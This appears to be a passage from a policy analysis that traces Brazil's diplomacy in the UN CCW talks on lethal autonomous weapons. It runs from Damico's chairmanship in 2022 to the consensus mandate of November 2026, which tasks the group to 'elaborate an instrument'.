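On 11 February 2022 the parties designated Flávio Soares Damico, Brazil's special representative to the Conference on Disarmament, as the next chair. They used a written silence procedure, in which a nomination takes effect unless someone objects before a deadline. Opponents of a treaty did not block him, although Brazil had been calling for a treaty since 2018. They risked little, because a chair can draft the report and steer the discussion but cannot adopt anything over an objection.

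The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists ten working papers that Damico had to reconcile. They included the draft protocol, a set of principles and good practices from the United States and five allies, and a Russian paper on applying international law. The group began meeting in March but did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, the first day of its second and last week. In between, Damico held six days of informal meetings.

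For the July session he circulated a draft with conclusions on both prohibitions and regulations, including detailed limits on developing and using the weapons. Stop Killer Robots considered it a strong basis for a treaty and reported that nearly all states engaged constructively with it for four days. This engagement broke down on the fifth day. Moyes (2022) wrote in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* that Russia had effectively vetoed any progress.

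The report that the group did adopt lists five options, from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures, without recommending one. It recognises that a state bears international responsibility for any wrongful act involving these weapons, and that people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. The point about state responsibility somewhat supports Brazil's case on accountability, since a government could not excuse an unlawful attack by blaming the machine. But the conclusions create no new duty and do not use the phrase "human control".

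### Why Brazil did not sponsor the 23-party paper

Brazil sponsored none of the ten papers. Its absence is most noticeable in the paper by Argentina and 22 other states (2022), which Austria, Chile and Mexico signed. That paper sets out a version of the two-tier approach in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that are not sufficiently predictable or controllable, and limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of the rest.

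Brazil sponsored papers in 2020 and 2021 but none in the two years it presided. No source gives the reason, but the most likely one is that a chair's country avoids taking sides. Belgium's conduct supports this inference. It co-sponsored a paper with Brazil and seven other states in 2020. In 2021, when its own ambassador presided, it sponsored none of the papers that UNODA lists, and seven of its eight co-sponsors from 2020 wrote about ethics without it. In 2022, with Damico in the chair, Belgium signed the 23-party paper.

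A disagreement over the paper's content is less likely, because Damico suggested almost the same limits in March 2023. Brazil might have disliked the paper's warning that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if it produced a substantive outcome. Missile defence may also explain why Brazil was absent from the Chile–Mexico draft. But neither reason would explain why Brazil stopped sponsoring papers altogether.

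### The attempt to rephrase the ban

The parties allotted the GGE another ten days in 2023. Russia had insisted on that number, while many others wanted twenty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *No meaningful progress at the UN Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Damico remained chair. He told delegates in *Closing Remarks of the Chair* (2023) that by the end of the March session he had five new proposals in addition to the ten from 2022.

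Fifty-seven speakers had addressed how to characterise the weapons. Damico thought consensus on a definition would be difficult, but he saw views converging on "systems other than ordnance" that can engage targets without human intervention. This definition might have excluded the anti-tank round discussed in the 2018 talks, because artillery rounds are ordnance. Only twenty speakers addressed accountability, but Damico believed the group was close enough on that subject to agree some conclusions that year.

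His main suggestion concerned the two-tier approach. Some delegations had warned that prohibiting a class of weapons would stigmatise emerging technology, so Damico proposed that states instead make a "positive commitment" not to develop and use systems that humans cannot control or supervise. Brazil had made a similar move in 2018 when it asked for a duty of control instead of a ban. Damico's commitment covered development as well as use, so it amounted to a prohibition. The new wording could have reassured governments that disliked the word "prohibition", but those that wanted to remain free to develop or use such systems had little reason to accept the commitment unless it was political rather than legally binding. Damico spoke of "commitments or obligations" and left the parties to decide which it would be.

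The May session ended in the early hours of Saturday 20 May. The day before, Russia had insisted that observer states, international organisations and civil society leave the room, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). The group's main conclusion was that states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Article 36 called this circular. It is also a weak test, because a weapon passes if it has any lawful use. The radar-hunting munition would pass even if its owner meant to send it over a city, because somebody could lawfully use it over an empty stretch of sea.

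Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) noted a more useful point, that states must ensure compliance throughout a weapon's life cycle, which at least extends to design and testing. But Acheson's *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (2023) pointed out that most delegations had wanted the group to elaborate clear prohibitions and restrictions. Damico had proposed separating acceptable from unacceptable weapons by whether humans can control them. The main conclusion instead separated them by whether any lawful use is possible, a test IHL already required.

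### Belén and the Ibero-American summit

While Damico prepared the March session, Costa Rica and a local organisation, FUNPADEM, opened a second diplomatic track by hosting the first regional intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons on 23–24 February 2023. Governments there adopted the Belén Communiqué and pledged to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, according to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. In the communiqué, they called meaningful human control "paramount" but set no roadmap.

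The campaign release *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (Scoop, 2023) names Brazil among the 29 regional states at the conference and attributes the communiqué to 33 states. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported more than 30 endorsements. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent states, so Brazil must have endorsed the communiqué if the count of 33 is right. It very probably did in any case, because the communiqué asks for what Brazil had sought since 2018.

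Costa Rica led and Brazil followed, but some of the communiqué's language may come from Brazil's earlier work. The communiqué warns that emerging technologies "pose concrete challenges" to peace and security, and it calls for human control to prevent "further dehumanization of warfare". Both phrases appear in the 2022 Chile–Mexico paper, which its sponsors based on the text they had written with Brazil. The sponsors could, however, have added the phrases after Brazil dropped out.

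In March 2023 the Ibero-American summit, which joins the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking governments of Latin America with Spain, Portugal and Andorra, issued a special communiqué on autonomous weapons. Brazil is a member and presumably endorsed the text, SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre o impacto social e humanitario das armas autonomas*. The preamble cites Costa Rica's Belén conference, again the regional precedent, and repeated calls by the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and others for states to negotiate a binding instrument. Those passages add political support from three European governments but contain no commitment.

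### Where Latin American governments differed

Governments in the region disagreed about autonomous weapons that target people. In September 2021 ten states, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay, wanted to ban all of them. They argued that a machine reading biometric markers would miss cultural nuances in how people signal surrender. The prohibitions reported for Brazil, Chile and Mexico did not name this category, and the Chile–Mexico draft does not include it. Under their approach, an anti-personnel weapon might be lawful if an operator watched it and could intervene. That would answer the argument about surrender only if the operator could see the person clearly and had time to react. Caribbean governments took the stricter view in September 2023, in a declaration that Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023)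 quotes as seeking a ban on systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons".

They also differed over whether to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. The states that proposed Draft Protocol VI were still trying to write the treaty there in 2022, but at the Belén conference Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed possible action in the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council, and the communiqué mentions "other multilateral fora". Caribbean governments had a practical reason to look elsewhere because they had no representation in the CCW, as Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* observed. Brazil, which was chairing the CCW's talks, kept its effort there.

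The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote. In 2016 it approved talks on a nuclear weapons ban by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The talks produced a treaty the following year, but every nuclear-armed state had voted against them or abstained. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might also lack the countries most likely to build them. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that a treaty can still influence governments that don't join, citing the United States, which had launched only one cluster munition strike since other states banned those weapons in 2008.

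## The push for treaty negotiations in 2025 and 2026

In November 2023, at the end of Damico's two years as chair, the CCW's parties gave the GGE a more concrete mandate. It was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by 2026 (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Governments could draft the contents of an instrument without first deciding whether it would be a treaty or a political declaration. Brazil spent the next three years trying to turn that work into treaty negotiations.

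### The rolling text and its two tiers

At the group's second session of 2024, the new chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a draft, which delegates called the rolling text. He kept revising it, and by September 2025 it had a separate box for each part of a possible instrument, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes.

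The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons joined with other technology into a single system that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. This definition very probably covers the loitering munition that searches for a radar that matches a stored signature. The chair's wording does not require the weapon to be able to learn, a point that Brazil's 2020 definitions had left unclear.

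The rolling text follows a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. A munition whose behaviour its crew cannot predict would be a natural candidate for prohibition. A radar-hunting munition could stay legal if its crew knew what it would attack and limited its search to a small area and a short time. A government that relies on automated missile defence can accept this approach more easily than a general ban. However, the approach settles little until states agree on a test for which weapons to prohibit, because a narrow test would leave nearly all of them only restricted.

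The December version also opened with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen a paragraph until the last day. This became important in September 2026.

### What the joint statement called "sufficient"

On 5 September 2025, the last day of that year's talks, Brazil delivered a statement it had drafted with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. It spoke for 39 parties, including itself, and for the observers Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) said that the rolling text was already "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate of this GGE" and that its elements were a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". The states were willing to keep improving the draft until the mandate ended and to leave any remaining disputes to the negotiators.

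This was a good answer to governments that wanted every paragraph settled before negotiations began, since negotiations are meant to settle disputed paragraphs. But the 42 states asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying that it had to be binding, which probably helped Brazil collect signatures. France and Germany, which had proposed a political declaration in 2017, joined, as did fourteen other NATO members and Pakistan. Britain did not, although Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out that it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not join either.

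That November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted nearly the same text to the parties' annual meeting as working paper WP.5. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and the observer Samoa were no longer listed. This brought the list to 42 parties and two observers. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* gives a total of 46, apparently because it added the four newcomers without subtracting Malawi and Samoa.

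The parties did not debate the paper. Brazil complained in its own paper for the meeting, WP.11, that procedural disputes had prevented substantive discussion for the third year in a row. In den Bosch could not present his oral report.

### Human judgement alongside control

Brazil was more specific in WP.11 than in the joint statement. It wanted a legally binding instrument and called the rolling text a "sound basis for negotiations towards that goal". It also endorsed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a "pivotal element" in complying with IHL. In 2020, it had argued that control was the only concept that could ensure responsible use.

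In October 2025, Brazil was still using its older phrase, "meaningful human control", in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. It seems to have kept that phrase for New York and adopted the chair's in Geneva, where the wording had to be acceptable to every party.

Adding "judgement" arguably improves Brazil's standard, because the operator in the American example at Rio who presses the button by reflex would not meet it. The change also brings Brazil closer to the American position.

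"Context-appropriate" is riskier because a government could argue that when an enemy is jamming radio links, the appropriate amount of control over a loitering munition after launch is none. Whether the standard would prevent this depends on the rules that accompany it, such as limits on the area and length of the search. Brazil still had reason to accept a standard that varies with context, because it had wanted more flexibility for missile defence than for attacks in populated areas.

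### The General Assembly as a second track

Brazil also worked through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It was then one of 16 original sponsors of the 2024 draft (United Nations, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*) and one of 21 for the 2025 draft (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand sponsored both drafts and later joined Brazil's proposal for CCW negotiations.

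Brazil seems to have wanted the resolutions to support the Geneva talks rather than replace them. When it explained its 2023 vote, it said that the GGE "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience", but that states should wait for the CCW to decide the group's next mandate. In 2025 it asked delegations both to support that year's resolution and to help the GGE finish its work.

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the latest resolution, Magnus Løvold reported in his newsletter Spoiler Alert (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but they kept their veto at the CCW's conference three weeks later.

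### The agreed elements and what they left out

The GGE finished its last session in the early hours of 5 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus. The following week, in den Bosch presented the report and listed its main contents: a characterisation of autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The characterisation was close to the agreed definition that the Russian delegate at Rio in 2020 had asked for before anything else.

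Brazil spoke for 47 states during the session, delivering a statement it had drafted with Ireland and Norway. It again asked for negotiations based on the group's results. Algeria delivered a statement for the CCW's African parties. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported using the elements as a basis for negotiations.

The group had made concessions to reach consensus. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the final report omitted all references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had included. The prohibitions were also weaker. In particular, the group had not recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced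 fundamental changes at the last minute.

The loss of traceability affects Brazil's argument about accountability. If a loitering munition dives at a radar beside a hospital, investigators need to know which signal it detected, what it compared the signal with and who set the search area. A general commitment to accountability is much less useful if nobody has to keep records of this. Predictability matters before launch, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot judge whether launching it is lawful.

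Brazil nevertheless called the elements a "firm foundation for future negotiations". Negotiators could restore the missing passages, but in the CCW they would need the agreement of the delegations that had removed them.

### The seven-state proposal

At the preparatory meeting, Brazil wanted a mandate to negotiate and said that merely continuing the GGE's discussions was "not an acceptable outcome". On the opening day, according to the United Nations transcript, it described a binding protocol as its "strong preference", a slightly more flexible position than the one it took on starting negotiations.

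In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a formal proposal, summarised in Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). An expert group open to all parties would meet in Geneva for three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven states asked the negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September and did not list any prohibitions or restrictions themselves.

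This request was more demanding than the 2018 proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile, which had no deadline. The timetable was also ambitious. The GGE had just taken thirty days of formal meetings over three years to agree on elements without deciding their legal status, and the seven states wanted a full treaty text in less time.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a compromise on 23 October. Negotiators would have fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 to complete a "draft protocol". The compromise kept the seven states' main demand but allowed another year and five more days of meetings.

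The United States had outlined a different approach in September. It wanted a multiyear mandate with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how governments apply IHL to these weapons. It accepted that such work could inform "the elaboration of an instrument" but did not ask for a protocol.

### The Russian and American objections

Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position was unchanged. It said that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It called human control important for complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose the "forms and methods" of that control. It said the next GGE should remain a forum for discussions.

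Austria replied that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Two armies might own the same radar-hunting munition. The first keeps a communications link and an officer ready to call off the attack, while the second considers it enough to choose the search area before launch. If each government may define control for itself, both armies comply, but civilians near the radar have much less protection from the second. Russia's argument about benefits does not resolve this problem either. Under a two-tier treaty, states could keep the weapons that reduce harm, provided they used them within the agreed limits.

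The United States objected on more practical grounds, saying the GGE had run out of time to agree on how existing IHL rules apply and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. If engineers add five radar signatures to the munition's library, for example, it is not obvious whether lawyers must review the weapon again. France, which was open to negotiations, also listed reviews of modified systems as unfinished work.

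New Zealand answered that the group had done enough to start negotiating, even on the points it had not settled. Mexico argued that the remaining differences showed that states had already identified what needed regulating. This seems right. Negotiators can form subgroups and consult engineers, as a discussion group can, and the consensus rule would still let the United States block a text it disliked. The United States would mainly lose the option of talking indefinitely without accepting or refusing a treaty.

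Singapore raised a better objection to moving quickly, which was that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Those states can decline a protocol, and Brazil's proposal offered no way to make them join. But Singapore's preferred remedy, more detailed technical discussion, assumes that the holdouts lack understanding. Russia had taken part in more than a decade of discussion and had just accepted a characterisation of the weapons, but still opposed new rules.

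### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda that day, and the parties finished just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The seven states had led the push for a binding treaty, and a large majority of the conference wanted a mandate to negotiate one. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties instead told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group has until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

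| Mandate | Task | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October 2026 | Negotiate a new protocol | Three sessions and 25 days in 2027, with a draft that year | Binding |
| Schialer's draft, October 2026 | Negotiate and complete a draft protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Binding |
| US suggestions, September 2026 | Clarify existing IHL and develop practical measures | Several years, with more sessions a year | Left open |
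| Adopted, 21 November 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Two years, to 2028 | Left to the GGE's recommendation |

The adopted mandate matches Schialer's draft in length but is closer to the American suggestions on legal form. Observers disagreed about its value. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, reported that the parties had opened a path to an agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result "an empty agreement".

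Tegmark's description is a little too harsh. The parties asked the GGE for "possible measures" in 2021, for "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now for the instrument itself. But Russia or the United States can still object to any paragraph of it or prevent the GGE from recommending a binding form. If the group does recommend one, the parties must still agree to adopt the protocol.

### Whether Brazil would negotiate elsewhere

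Supporters of a treaty could now start talks outside the CCW, as governments did for cluster munitions. Brazil refused to take part in the cluster munitions talks. When it abstained on a 2023 resolution about the resulting convention, Brazil said a parallel process was not "consistent with the objective of strengthening" the CCW. The same objection would apply to separate talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Brazil was still calling the CCW the "best path" to meaningful rules.

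Brazil's other complaints were about the cluster munitions treaty itself. It objected that the treaty let states keep munitions with sophisticated mechanisms that only a few advanced arms industries produce, and it criticised the "interoperability clause", which concerns military cooperation with countries outside the treaty. These complaints don't necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, since Brazil could help write a treaty without such provisions. But they suggest that it would distrust rules that favoured countries with better technology, such as an exemption for weapons with the most accurate sensors.

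Brazil's record on cluster munitions therefore suggests reluctance, but it does not prove that Brazil would stay away again. Brazil wanted only a gradual ban on cluster munitions and spoke of complying with IHL in "any possible use" of them, so it may have been protecting a military option. On autonomous weapons, by contrast, it has led the demand for a treaty. It also supports the convention banning anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW, and told the First Committee in 2025 that it was worried about the erosion of that ban. In September 2026 it said it preferred the CCW, but added that a treaty "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

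Article 8 of the CCW might let Brazil pursue negotiations without consensus while staying in the convention it wants to strengthen. Under this route, which Stop Killer Robots has promoted, one or more parties send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who notifies the others. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen do, the Secretary-General must convene a conference, so no single state could stop it from opening. At the preparatory meeting, Panama proposed exploring Article 8, and Palestine wanted to use it if the Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. Brazil did not mention it in either of its statements there. It is also unclear whether such a conference could adopt a protocol by vote, because Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention".
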